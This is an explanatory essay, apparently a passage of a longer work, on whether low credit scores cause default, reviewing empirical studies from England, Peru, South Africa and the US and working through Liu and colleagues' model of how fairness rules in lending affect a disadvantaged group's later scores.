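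A damaged reputation can raise the price of credit or cut it off at many lenders, because they all see the same negative information. It can also weaken the borrower's reasons for repaying. In *A Quantitative Theory of the Credit Score*, Chatterjee, Corbae and colleagues model a market in which lenders can't observe how patient a borrower is and infer it from behaviour. People in the model repay partly to keep lenders' good opinion, even though the direct penalty for default is small. Someone whose score is already poor has less reputation to protect. Testing this requires a situation in which the future reward for repaying changes but the current loan does not.

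A low score can also make default less likely. A refusal can stop someone from borrowing too much, and Chava and colleagues found that card defaults rose after higher scores had prompted banks to raise limits. A low score can also serve as a warning. In a field experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers, *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, by Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, found that sending some borrowers messages that their FICO score was available to view reduced their late payments and raised their scores. Whether a low score causes default overall therefore depends on which effects are larger, and for which borrowers.

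### Changing the score but not the file

A rule about hard inquiries comes closest to the imaginary experiment. Some scores count several inquiries within 14 days as one, so a second inquiry on day 14 leaves the count at one, while a second inquiry on day 15 raises it to two. The borrower's file lists both inquiries either way. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) compared people on either side of this cutoff and found that an extra counted inquiry lowered the score by five points on average.

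The lower score had no effect on default among people with clean records, but it raised default by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people who already had negative entries in their files. Duarte and Fonseca calculate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default in this second group is self-fulfilling.

A rise of 3.2 percentage points in default is large for a five-point change in score. On the invented scorecard, a five-point gap corresponds to a difference in default risk of at most about 2.1 percentage points. Perhaps five points matter mostly when they move someone across a lender's cutoff. If so, a 50-point drop wouldn't raise default by ten times as much, and the effect on people far from any cutoff could be close to zero.

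Purnanandam and Wirth report a much larger effect in *Can Credit Rating Affect Credit Risk?*, a study of an online lending marketplace. They compared repayment among borrowers of similar risk whose credit scores differed because of a regulatory change in March 2020. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*, a FICO score one standard deviation higher reduced the default rate by 76% over the following year. A reduction of that size would cut 10 defaults per 100 borrowers to two or three.

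This design works only if the rule changed borrowers' scores without also changing their finances, a condition that was hard to meet in March 2020. Congress passed the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law, that month. The share of borrowers with subprime scores then fell faster than before. *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (2021), a Federal Reserve note, attributes this largely to the law's forbearance provisions, which let people postpone payments. Forbearance protects a borrower's score, but it also leaves the borrower with more cash. If the borrowers with higher scores also had more payment relief, some of the 76% is due to the relief.

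The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. On the invented scorecard, two borrowers with default risks of 10% and 2.4%, a 76% difference, are about 90 points apart, and that gap reflects all the information the model uses. If a standard deviation on the platform is near 90 points, a causal effect of 76% would mean that borrowers' own circumstances explain almost none of the difference in risk. That is hard to reconcile with Duarte and Fonseca, who found no effect among people with clean records.

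People who borrow on one online platform also differ from the general population, and 2020 was an unusual year for both income and credit reporting. The study supports the idea that scores can affect default, but its 76% figure is not a reliable estimate of the size of that effect in an ordinary year.

### Loan officers at a high-cost lender in England

An English study shows more of what happens between a loan and later trouble. *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2017) uses the records of a lender that made small, short-term loans through a chain of shops. The main sample has 51,355 first-time applicants from 2012 to 2015. The typical loan was £200 for six months, and the average annualised interest rate was above 700%. Nearly half of the applicants already had a default in their credit files. The average credit score in the sample was 539, and scores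 ranged from 353 to 648.

The lender assigned applicants to loan officers by chance, except that it tried to match people with an officer who spoke their language. Officers decided for themselves whether to approve a first loan, and some approved more than others. Two similar applicants at the same shop in the same week could therefore get different answers from different officers.

Liberman and colleagues measured leniency as an officer's approval rate for the month minus the shop's, leaving out the applicant being studied. Applicants who met an officer 10 percentage points more lenient than the shop average were 2.2 percentage points more likely to take a loan. By the end of the quarter in which they applied, their credit scores were 0.104% lower on average. The researchers attribute the whole difference to the extra 2.2 in 100 applicants, since only they borrowed because of the officer.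 Dividing 0.104% by 0.022 gives an average drop of 4.7% for those borrowers, or about 25 points on their scores. A year after the application, the drop was 9.5%, or about 50 points.

The calculation assumes that an officer affects the applicant's finances only through the loan. This is plausible, because the two met only once and the law forbade officers to give financial advice. It also assumes that lenient officers aren't stricter than their colleagues towards any kind of applicant. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, found that loan examiners at a British high-cost lender were biased against immigrant and older applicants. Such a bias could distort the comparison if it varied between officers, but not if they all shared it. In the 2017 study, lenient officers approved more people in every age, sex and credit-score group that the researchers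 checked.

Borrowers did not repay their debts any worse in the quarter when they took the loan. If anything, debt collectors checked their files slightly less often. Missed payments therefore can't explain the immediate drop in the score. The scoring model seems to have lowered it because of the loan itself.

Over the following year, borrowers applied more often for ordinary credit, such as bank loans and credit cards, but their short-term borrowing increased while their ordinary borrowing didn't. Liberman and colleagues interpret this as rationing, meaning that borrowers sought ordinary credit and couldn't get it. The pattern could also mean that borrowers applied for loans they would have been refused even without the lower score.

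The evidence on default is much weaker. The 2017 draft reports more default a year after the loan and describes the process as self-fulfilling. But the estimated rise in the chance of having any default was 37 percentage points, give or take 56. County court judgments for debt rose by 0.41 per borrower, which is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level.

The journal version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (2021), no longer makes this claim. Liberman and colleagues conclude that high-cost credit lowers scores and reduces later bank credit "even though it does not affect future debt repayment". They describe a self-reinforcing stigma, in which a loan from a high-cost lender makes banks less willing to lend, so the borrower stays with high-cost lenders. This harms borrowers, but it isn't a self-fulfilling prediction of default. If repayment doesn't get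 worse, the lower score overstates the borrower's risk.

### Was it the borrower's reputation?

The case for a reputation effect depends on a comparison with the lender's weakest applicants. The lender normally required a score of at least 400, and the approval rate jumped from about 20% just below that cutoff to about 55% just above it. Liberman and colleagues compared applicants on either side to see how a loan affects someone whose score is already very low. They found no clear effect on these people's scores, credit searches or defaults.

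Bayes' rule describes how new evidence should change a belief. Under this rule, learning that an applicant took a high-cost loan should change a bank's estimate much less if the bank was already almost sure the applicant was a bad risk. Suppose bad risks are three times as likely as good risks to take such a loan. A bank that thought an applicant had a 20% chance of being a bad risk should raise its estimate to 43% when it sees the loan. A bank that already put the chance at 95% should raise it only to 98%.

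Liberman and colleagues argue that the cost of repaying the loan can't explain harm that appears only among people with better scores. At interest rates above 700%, that cost should hurt low scorers at least as much as other borrowers.

The argument is sensible, but the 2017 estimates are too imprecise to establish the contrast. The table gives the estimated effects one year after taking a loan, with 95% margins of error calculated from the draft's standard errors.

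| Outcome after one year | Average applicant | Applicants near the 400 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any default | +37 points (±56) | −13 points (±32) |
| County court judgments | +0.41 (±0.46) | +0.18 (±0.46) |
| Searches for ordinary credit | +1.11 (±0.99) | +0.64 (±1.91) |

For court judgments and credit searches, the estimates near the cutoff are compatible with an effect as large as the effect for the average applicant. An estimate that differs clearly from zero in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the effect differs between the groups.

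The contrast in scores is sharper, at 9.5% for the average applicant and about 1% near the cutoff. This may be partly because low scorers had little room to fall. A 10% drop from 400 would be to 360, close to the lowest score in the sample. The draft also reports that the number of applicants changes abruptly at 400. This can be a sign that people manipulated scores to get across the cutoff, but the researchers saw no pattern that suggested this. They acknowledge that people with low scores differ from others in many ways besides reputation.

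Reputation remains the best explanation for the immediate drop in scores, since repayment hadn't worsened by then. It also fits evidence from the United States, where payday lenders mostly don't report to the main credit bureaus. Liberman and colleagues cite work by Bhutta, Skiba and Tobacman that found no effect of payday loans there on later credit scores.

A loan can also improve other lenders' opinion of a borrower. Balyuk found that banks extended more credit to people after they got Prosper loans, especially to those with weaker credit histories. The same reasoning predicts this, because another lender's approval should change a bank's opinion most when that opinion was low.

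In Paraguay, Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues (2019) studied a bank that used an algorithm with a strict cutoff to lend to people it couldn't assess by its usual methods. Applicants who narrowly qualified went on to have lower credit scores, but there was only limited evidence that they had more unpaid debt. This is close to the English result.

English loans of this kind are now much rarer. According to Fair4All Finance (2024), payday loans, home-collected credit and rent-to-own agreements fell from about 4% of outstanding British consumer credit to about 0.3% in a decade. Other expensive forms of borrowing may still carry the stigma, but the study can't show how strong it would be.

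### Currency movements and credit ratings in Peru

Peru offers better evidence that a bad rating alone reduces access to credit. Its banking regulator requires banks to rate each consumer from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss) according to how late their payments are. If someone borrows from several banks, all of them are supposed to adopt the worst rating from any bank that holds at least 20% of the person's debt. Many Peruvians owed money in both soles and US dollars, so a change in the exchange rate could push a bad loan over the 20% line. Garmaise and Natividad (2017) used these changes in *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints*.

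Suppose a borrower is far behind on a dollar loan worth 1,980 soles and up to date on a loan of 8,020 soles from another bank. The bad loan is 19.8% of the total debt, so the second bank can ignore it. If the dollar rises by 1.3%, the bad loan passes 20%, and the second bank has to downgrade the borrower, even though the borrower has done nothing differently. If the bad loan were in soles and the good one in dollars, the same rise would reduce the bad loan's share.

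Garmaise and Natividad found that borrowers just above the line received worse ratings, and the difference was clear for up to five months. They then borrowed less over the next three years and were less likely to start a relationship with a new bank. Their unused credit lines also shrank. The effect lasted even though banks had all the information they needed to see that the downgrade was an accident.

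Garmaise and Natividad also looked at people whose banks had all given them the worst rating. They estimate that the rating itself accounts for 25% to 65% of the later fall in these people's borrowing, depending on the period, and that the rest reflects whatever got them into trouble. This estimate is relevant to how long a bureau should keep bad entries.

The 2017 English draft cites the Peruvian study as evidence that changes in a credit score affect later repayment, but that study's repayment findings are mixed. Borrowers just above the line were more likely to pay down their most delinquent loans and to clear their card balances within a year, which Garmaise and Natividad call a "wake-up call". They were also more likely to leave the consumer loan market within two or three years. They may have left because lenders refused them or because they chose to stop borrowing, and neither is a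 default.

Unlike an American credit score, a Peruvian rating also determines how much a bank must set aside for a loan, from 1% of the loan's value if the rating is normal to 100% if it is a loss. A downgrade therefore costs the bank money even if the bank still trusts the borrower. Borrowers may lose some credit because of this rule rather than because of a damaged reputation. The sample also consists of people who already had at least one badly rated loan, so we can learn little from it about borrowers with clean records.

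### Randomised interest rates in South Africa

Comparing borrowers who pay high and low interest rates usually mixes the effect of the rate with differences between the people who accept each rate. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2009) separated the two in an experiment with a South African lender, which mailed former customers loan offers at randomly chosen rates. After accepting, some people learned that they would pay a lower rate than the letter had promised. They had agreed to the same offer as those who got no discount, so any difference in repayment came from the rate.

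Liberman and colleagues cite Karlan and Zinman's experiment as showing that high interest rates worsen repayment through moral hazard, in which borrowers make less effort to repay when they gain less from doing so. A higher rate can also strain a borrower's budget, as an extra monthly payment did for some people in Burke and colleagues' credit-builder experiment. Karlan and Zinman also told some borrowers that they could keep a low rate on future loans if they repaid on time. These borrowers defaulted less, which fits the idea that people repay better when they have something to lose by defaulting. But the experiment varied the terms of one lender's loans and did not change anyone's credit score, so it tests only how a lender's terms affect default.

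### When two different predictions can both come true

If the price of a loan affects default, more than one prediction about the same borrowers can be correct. The usual reference for this idea is Gustavo Manso's *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (2013), which models corporate bonds. In the model, a company's rating affects its financial health and therefore its chance of repaying, which determines what the rating should be. Liberman and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that consumer credit could work the same way and settle at more than one equilibrium, a state in which lenders' beliefs and borrowers' behaviour confirm each other.

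In an invented example, 100 borrowers look identical to a lender. Of these, 14 will default whatever the loan costs. Another 11 can afford up to $900 in interest and will default if charged more. The other 75 will always repay. Each default costs the lender $4,000.

A lender that expects 14% of these people to default needs to charge each of them about $651 to break even. That is below $900, so the 11 vulnerable borrowers can afford it, and 14% default. A lender that expects 25% to default needs to charge $1,333, which the vulnerable borrowers can't afford, so 25% default. Each lender's forecast matches its results, so neither would find a mistake by comparing them. A model retrained on either set of results would learn that lender's default rate as a fact about the borrowers.

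This depends on how many borrowers a higher price would cause to default. If only two borrowers were vulnerable instead of 11, a lender that assumed both would default would expect a 16% default rate and charge $762. Both could afford that, so the default rate would be 14%, and only the lower price could last.

Competition can also end the bad equilibrium. A rival that charged everyone $900 would see 14% default and make about $214 profit per loan, so it would have good reason to undercut the lender charging $1,333. The higher price lasts only if no lender tries a lower one, perhaps because they all trust the same pessimistic score. A company issuing bonds faces a similar problem when investors all rely on the same few ratings, but it can publish accounts and meet investors to change their minds, and a consumer can't do the same with lenders.

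### Whether scoring companies would want to prevent these defaults

A company that builds credit scores could, in principle, design them to cause fewer defaults. Duarte and Fonseca show that it would want to do so if it aimed to forecast accurately, but not if it aimed to separate defaulters from everyone else.

Suppose that 20 of 100 low scorers and 5 of 100 high scorers would default if lenders treated both groups alike, but loan refusals and higher prices cause four more low scorers to default. The best possible forecast for the low scorers rises from 20% to 24%. Because 24% is closer to an even chance, default becomes harder to predict for each low scorer, and the average squared error of the forecasts across both groups rises from 0.104 to 0.115. But the score now appears to separate defaulters from non-defaulters better. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the credit industry's favoured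 measure of separation, rises from 34 to 38. A company that judged its score by this statistic would conclude that the score had improved, when the only change was the four extra defaults.

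## How fairness rules affect borrowers' later scores

When a lender applies one cutoff to everyone, a group with lower scores gets fewer loans. Computer scientists have proposed fairness rules that would make lenders narrow this gap, often by approving more people from the lower-scoring group. The extra loans raise the scores of borrowers who repay and lower the scores of those who default. A fairness rule can therefore raise or lower the group's average score, depending on how many of the extra borrowers repay.

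*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and three colleagues at Berkeley, uses a simple model to show that two well-known fairness rules can lower a disadvantaged group's average score even when a lender interested only in profit would have raised it.

### The one-step model

The model has two groups, A and B, and a lender that decides once whether to give each person a loan. Borrowers then repay or default, their scores change, and the model stops. Group A is disadvantaged, meaning that a profit-seeking lender approves a smaller share of it than of group B.

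The lender's utility, u(x), is its expected profit from lending to someone with score x, which rises with the repayment probability, ρ(x). The score change, Δ(x), is the average number of points that a borrower with score x gains or loses by taking the loan. In their simulation, Liu and colleagues add 75 points for repayment and subtract 150 for default, which gives

Δ(x) = 75ρ(x) − 150(1 − ρ(x)) = 225ρ(x) − 150.

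This is zero when ρ = 2/3, so a loan raises the average score of people who repay more than two-thirds of the time. The lender breaks even at a higher repayment rate, which is 0.8 if a default costs four times what a repayment earns and about 0.91 if the ratio is ten.

Some people are therefore too risky for the lender even though a loan would, on average, raise their scores. With a loss-to-profit ratio of 4, these people have a 67% to 80% chance of repaying. With a ratio of 10, the range extends to 91% and includes the borrower with 608 points on the invented scorecard. That borrower has an 85.8% chance of repaying and would gain 43 points on average, but would lose 150 by defaulting.

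In this model, a lender that maximises profit can't lower a group's average score if it loses more than twice as much on a default as it earns on a repayment. Everyone it approves then has a repayment probability above two-thirds, which is high enough for their scores to rise on average, since a default lowers a score by 150 points and a repayment raises it by 75. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because a bank can lose the whole amount it lent but earns only the interest. The assumption may not hold for lenders that charge very high interest. A lender that earns as much on a repayment as it loses on a default breaks even on borrowers with a repayment probability of 0.5, who lose 37.5 points on average.

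### The outcome curve

A group's average score change adds up the changes of the people who get loans and counts everyone else as zero:

Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people whom the lender approves, and the sum runs over all scores. Liu and colleagues say a policy causes active harm to a group if Δμ is negative, and relative harm if Δμ would have been higher under the profit-maximising policy. A policy can cause relative harm and still raise the group's average score.

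The outcome curve plots Δμ, the change in a group's average score, against the selection rate β, the share of the group that gets a loan. It starts at zero, because nobody's score changes if nobody borrows. As β rises, the lender approves people from the highest score down. The first borrowers are the most likely to repay, so they raise the average quickly. Each later borrower is riskier and adds less, and once the repayment probability ρ falls below two-thirds, each new loan lowers the average.

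This makes the curve concave, meaning that its slope never increases as β rises. The slope at any point equals Δ(x) for the next person in line, and Δ(x) falls as scores fall. A concave curve has a single peak or a flat top, so lending can help a group up to some rate and hurt it beyond that. The argument depends only on people with higher scores gaining more from a loan on average, not on the specific figures of 75 and 150.

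### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

A profit-maximising lender approves everyone above the break-even point, whatever their group. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share, β, of groups A and B, but the lender can still choose what that share is.

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro objected to demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender could satisfy it by choosing reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable ones in the other. If repayment rates differed between the groups, demographic parity would also prevent a lender from approving exactly the applicants who would repay.

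They proposed equal opportunity instead, which requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. In symbols,

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B).

Each side of the equal opportunity condition is a group's true positive rate, the share of its members who would repay that get a loan. In the one-step model, this rate equals Σ π(x)τ(x)ρ(x) divided by Σ π(x)ρ(x). A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity because it approves everyone in both groups who would repay.

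Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders a better incentive to improve their predictions. If a lender can't tell who is reliable in a small group, a profit-maximising policy may turn away most of the group's reliable borrowers. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of reliable borrowers in this group as in others, and accept more defaults until it can predict better. The lender then loses money when it predicts poorly, and can reduce the loss by collecting better data. But the borrowers who default are also harmed because their scores fall, and the one-step model includes this effect.

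### A worked example

Suppose a lender with a loss-to-profit ratio of 4 faces 1,000 people, 180 in group A and 820 in group B:

| Repayment probability | Share of A | Share of B | Lender's expected profit per loan | Average score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 90% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | 30% | none | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | −1.5 | −37.5 |

The unit of profit is what the lender earns on one repaid loan. A profit-maximising lender approves only people with a repayment probability of 0.9, who make up 20% of group A and 90% of group B. Approved borrowers' scores rise by 52.5 points on average, so group A's average score rises by 0.2 × 52.5, or 10.5 points.

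The best selection rate for A is 50%. The extra 30% of the group gain 7.5 points each on average, which brings the group's average gain to 12.75 points. Lending to anyone in the bottom half lowers that average gain, and above a selection rate of 84% the group loses points on average.

Under demographic parity, the lender chooses the shared approval rate that earns it the most. Above 50%, each extra percentage point adds 1.8 borrowers in A, who lose the lender 2.7 units in total, and 8.2 in B, who earn it 4.1. The lender therefore raises the rate until it has approved 90% of both groups, when it runs out of good borrowers in B. That rate is well past the peak of A's outcome curve.

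Equal opportunity leads to slightly more lending in A. When the lender approves 90% of B, it approves 94.2% of B's repayers. To approve the same share of A's repayers, it has to approve about 92.6% of A.

| Policy | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B | A's average score change | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising | 20% | 90% | +10.5 | 387 |
| Best for A's average score | 50% | 90% | +12.75 | 360 |
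| Demographic parity | 90% | 90% | −2.25 | 252 |
| Equal opportunity | 92.6% | 90% | −3.2 | 245 |

Both fairness rules cause active harm here and reduce the lender's profit by more than a third. Group B's average score rises by 47.25 points under all four policies.

A group's average score can fall even when most of its members gain. Under demographic parity, 59% of group A repay and gain 75 points, while 31% default and lose 150, so the average falls. Under the profit-maximising policy, only 18% of the group gain and 2% lose. Someone who cares about how many people build a good record could prefer demographic parity, although it meets the model's definition of active harm. Liu and colleagues leave the spread of outcomes within a group to future work.

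### How the size of the group matters

In the example, the lender accepts losses on A because A is small. If A were a larger part of the population, those losses would matter more, and the lender would meet the rules partly by refusing people in B. The repayment probabilities in the table are the same as in the example, and only A's share changes.

| A's share of the population | Demographic parity: selection rates, A and B | A's score change | Equal opportunity: selection rates, A and B | A's score change |
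|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 90% and 90% | −2.25 | 92.6% and 90% | −3.2 |
| 22% | 90% and 90% | −2.25 | 50% and 58% | +12.75 |
| 30% | 50% and 50% | +12.75 | 50% and 58% | +12.75 |

When A is 22% of the population, equal opportunity produces the best possible result for A, while demographic parity still harms it. At 30%, both rules produce the best result for A. Reliable borrowers in B then bear some of the harm, as their selection rate drops from 90% to 50% or 58%.

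Liu and colleagues prove general versions of these results. If selecting A at B's profit-maximising rate would harm A, demographic parity causes active harm whenever A is a small enough share of the population. Equal opportunity can also cause active harm. At some population shares, each rule can also do better for A than profit maximisation. If the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but A's is lower, and repayment rises linearly with the score, there is typically a range of population shares where demographic parity harms A and equal opportunity helps it.

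Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group. Suppose half of A repay with probability 0.9 and the other half never repay, while 60% of B repay with probability 0.9 and 40% with probability 0.5. A profit-maximising lender approves 50% of A and 60% of B. This includes everyone in A who would repay but only 73% of those in B, because the rest are among B's riskier borrowers. Lending to that riskier group is too expensive, so the most profitable way to equalise the true positive rates is to reject some reliable borrowers in A. The lender cuts A's approval rate from 50% to about 36%, and A's average gain falls from 26 points to 19. Liu and colleagues attribute this effect to high inequality within the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity can't cause it when A starts with the lower approval rate, because the shared rate is then never below A's profit-maximising rate.

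A softer version of demographic parity avoids the harm in the original example. In this version, the lender pays a penalty for each percentage point of difference between the two selection rates. Closing the gap by one point costs the lender 0.9 units if it lends to people in A who repay 70% of the time, and 2.7 units if it lends to those who repay 50% of the time. With a penalty between these two figures, the lender stops after lending to 50% of A, which is the best rate for the group. But a regulator would need to know both costs to set the penalty correctly.

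### The TransRisk simulation

Liu and colleagues tested the rules on the white and Black score distributions in the Federal Reserve's 2003 TransRisk sample. They set the population at 82% white and 18% Black and tried loss-to-profit ratios of 4 and 10.

| Policy | Effect on Black borrowers' average score, ratio of 4 | Effect on Black borrowers' average score, ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising | No active harm | No active harm |
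| Demographic parity | Active harm | No active harm |
| Equal opportunity | No active harm | No active harm |

The loss-to-profit ratio determines how many white applicants the lender wants to approve. A lender with a ratio of 4 approves a large share of them, and demographic parity requires it to approve Black applicants at the same high rate, which is above the threshold where their average score starts to fall. A lender with a ratio of 10 is more selective with everyone, so the shared rate stays below that threshold. The threshold depends only on the group's repayment probabilities and the score points it gains or loses, not on the lender's costs.

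At a ratio of 4, equal opportunity and profit maximisation changed Black borrowers' average score by similar amounts. In this simulation, the choice of fairness rule therefore mattered more than whether the lender followed one.

The 18% share may make demographic parity look less harmful than it would be in the sample itself, where Black people are about 12% of the two groups combined. With a smaller Black group, the lender would set the shared approval rate closer to its preferred rate for white applicants and so make more risky loans.

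### Why equal opportunity does better in the TransRisk data

Equal opportunity leads to more lending in A than demographic parity does in the worked example, but to less lending to Black applicants in the TransRisk data. The difference comes from the people with the lowest scores.

In the example, even the riskiest people in A repay half the time, and they make up 39% of the group's repayers. When the lender approves 90% of both groups, it lends to 92.2% of the repayers in A and 94.2% of those in B. It has to lend to more people in A to make these two percentages equal.

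In the TransRisk sample, many Black people had scores so low that almost none of them avoided default. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked analysis of the data in the documentation of a fairness software library, shows that 7.9% of Black people and 1.8% of white people scored 2 or less on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the Black people who scored exactly 2, only about 2% avoided default. More generally, a Federal Reserve table places 62.6% of Black people and 28.6% of white people on the scorecard for files with a major blemish.

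A lender can refuse people at the very bottom of the scale and lose almost no repayers, so it can approve a given share of Black repayers with a lower selection rate than if risk were more evenly spread. Hardt and colleagues found that under demographic parity, Black people who would not default qualified more easily than non-defaulters in other groups. Equalising the true positive rates (the share of repayers approved in each group) therefore means approving fewer Black applicants than demographic parity requires.

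A small change to the worked example has the same effect. Suppose a tenth of group A never repay, instead of repaying half the time. Demographic parity still leads the lender to approve 90% of the group, and A's average still falls by 2.25 points. But those approvals now include everyone in A who would repay, so equal opportunity requires the lender to approve only 83% of the group, and A's average rises by 0.3 points. Which rule is better for A therefore depends on how often its lowest-scoring borrowers would repay, even though neither rule requires the lender to approve them.

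Which fairness rule reduces the lender's profit more also varies from case to case. Using TransRisk data for four racial and ethnic groups, and assuming that the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, Hardt and colleagues calculated that equal opportunity would preserve 92.8% of the maximum profit and demographic parity 69.8%. In the worked example, equal opportunity reduces profit slightly more than demographic parity because it requires more unprofitable loans.

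### When scores understate repayment

A lender's scores may also systematically underestimate group A's chance of repaying. The lender then lends too little to the group, and a fairness rule can partly correct this.

Suppose the 30% of A whom the lender rates at 0.7 actually repay with probability 0.9. The profit-maximising lender still refuses them, and the group's average rises by 10.5 points, although lending to them as well would have raised it by 26.25. Under demographic parity, the lender approves 90% of the group and the average rises by 11.25, so the rule now does slightly better than profit maximisation, whereas it caused active harm when the scores were correct. If the lender applies equal opportunity using its mistaken estimates, A's average rises by 10.3 points.

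Liu and colleagues show more generally that underestimation reduces lending to A under the profit-maximising policy and demographic parity, and also under equal opportunity if the errors meet one further condition. The profit-maximising lending rate then falls further below the best rate for the group, which leaves more room for a fairness rule to help.

Fairness rules are riskier when the lender overestimates how likely borrowers are to repay. If borrowers given a 0.7 probability of repaying actually repay with probability 0.65, a loan lowers their scores by 3.75 points on average instead of raising them by 7.5. In the TransRisk data, Black people generally repaid somewhat less often than white people with the same score, so advocates of fairness rules can't simply assume that scores understate Black borrowers' reliability.

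### Choosing loans by their effect on scores

Both fairness rules try to help group A by linking its loans to B's. Liu and colleagues suggest that the lender could instead maximise A's average score change directly, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. The best policy is then a simple cutoff. The lender approves more people in A until it reaches either the peak of the group's outcome curve or the limit on lost profit.

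In the worked example, the lender would approve 50% of group A. A's average score would rise by the full 12.75 points, and the lender would lose 7% of its profit, compared with 35% under demographic parity. If the lender were willing to give up only 3.5% of its profit, it could approve half of the people who repay 70% of the time, and A's average score would rise by about 11.6 points.

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) extended this idea in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*. Their method for training models aims to guarantee fair effects over time, not only equal treatment when the decision is made.

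The outcome-based approach gives lenders a clearer goal than either fairness rule, but lenders must know how a loan changes later scores. If a lender's estimate of that change, Δ(x), is wrong, it will stop lending at the wrong point. The approach also leaves out group B, so a large gap between the groups can remain. In the example, A gains 12.75 points and B gains 47.25, which widens the gap between their average scores by 34.5 points.

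All of these policies except profit maximisation generally need different cutoffs for different groups, which may be illegal when the groups are defined by race. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, studied separate cutoffs for lower-income areas instead and found that they could significantly reduce the gap in true positive rates between those areas and others. The effect on residents' later scores would depend on how many of the newly approved borrowers repay.

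### What if refusal lowers a score?

In the basic model, people who are refused a loan keep the same score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unsuccessful application can lower a score by a few points but consider this small compared with the drop after a default. In their model, the harm from denied credit appears as a growing gap between the groups, because the group with more loans gains more points.

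In the credit files studied by Chava, Paradkar and Zhang, unsuccessful bank applicants lost only about five points, which suggests that the penalty for being refused a loan is small. A penalty of that size changes the results of the worked example little. The profit-maximising policy then raises A's average score by 6.5 points, and demographic parity lowers it by 2.75.

When the penalty for a refusal exceeds about 18 points, demographic parity becomes better for A than profit maximisation, because it refuses only 10% of the group instead of 80%. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a penalty of 50 points in most of its simulations with the TransRisk data. With that penalty, A's average score in the worked example would fall by 29.5 points under profit maximisation and by 7.25 under demographic parity. A loan would then be better than a refusal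 for anyone with a repayment probability above 44%.

A 50-point drop is hard to justify as the direct effect of one loan refusal on a credit score, though it might be more accurate for someone whose refusal leads to other trouble, such as losing a job. A fixed penalty is also a poor description of the effect on someone with no accounts, who may have no score to lower.

### How many points borrowers gain or lose

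The results are even more sensitive to the gain for repayment. Valdrighi and colleagues tried gains of 37.5, 75 and 150 points, keeping the loss for default at 150. Applying these figures to the worked example, with no penalty for refusal, changes A's results as follows:

| Gain for repayment | Repayment probability at which Δ is zero | Profit-maximising | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
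|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | 0.80 | +3.75 | −24.4 | −25.8 |
| 75 points | 0.67 | +10.5 | −2.25 | −3.2 |
| 150 points | 0.50 | +24 | +42 | +42 |

If the gain were 79 points instead of 75, demographic parity would no longer lower A's average. The example shows that active harm is possible, but a small change in an assumed number can remove it.

Repaying a loan probably raises many borrowers' scores by less than 75 points, as the St. Louis experiment with credit-builder loans suggested. If repayment added only 15 points, even someone with a 90% chance of repaying would lose 1.5 points on average, and the profit-maximising policy would slightly lower A's average score too. The English high-cost loans fit the model less well, because they seem to have lowered borrowers' scores before any difference in repayment appeared.

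The number of points a borrower loses by defaulting also varies. On the invented scorecard, a first 90-day delinquency lowers the score of a borrower with a clean record by 138 points, but another one doesn't lower the score of someone who already has one in the past two years. Scores also can't fall below the bottom of the scale, and Liu and colleagues adjust the point changes there. Demographic parity adds loans mainly for borrowers with low scores, whose credit records are often already damaged. If people in the bottom half of group A lost only 50 points by defaulting, a loan would raise their scores by 12.5 points on average, and demographic parity would raise the group's average score by almost 18 points.

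### What counts as repayment

The TransRisk repayment rates cover all of a person's debts rather than one additional loan, which greatly changes the model's results. At a score of 620, a repayment probability of 82% implies an average gain of 34.5 points from a loan. With the 2% default rate that Hardt and colleagues give for individual new loans at that score, the average gain would be 70.5 points.

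The simulation may therefore exaggerate how many borrowers are harmed by a loan. But the 2% figure may be too low, because it comes from people whom lenders chose to approve. It also leaves out cases where a new loan causes missed payments on older debts, as happened in the credit-builder experiment. The right figure for the model would come from comparing all of a person's payments with and without the loan, but the TransRisk sample has no such comparison.

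The theory also assumes that one repayment curve, ρ(x), applies to both groups, but Liu and colleagues use separate curves for Black and white borrowers in their simulation. A lender that maximises profit with this information would set different cutoffs for the two groups, even with no fairness rule. Most real lenders use the same cutoff for everyone, so the profit-maximising policy in the simulation doesn't quite describe current lending.

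### When borrowers apply again

The model follows only one round of lending. Liu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that lenders periodically review and redesign their systems, and that over longer periods wider economic changes may outweigh the effect of loan decisions. But a lender may earn more from a borrower's second loan than from the first, so estimates from a single round can also be wrong about how much a fairness rule costs the lender.

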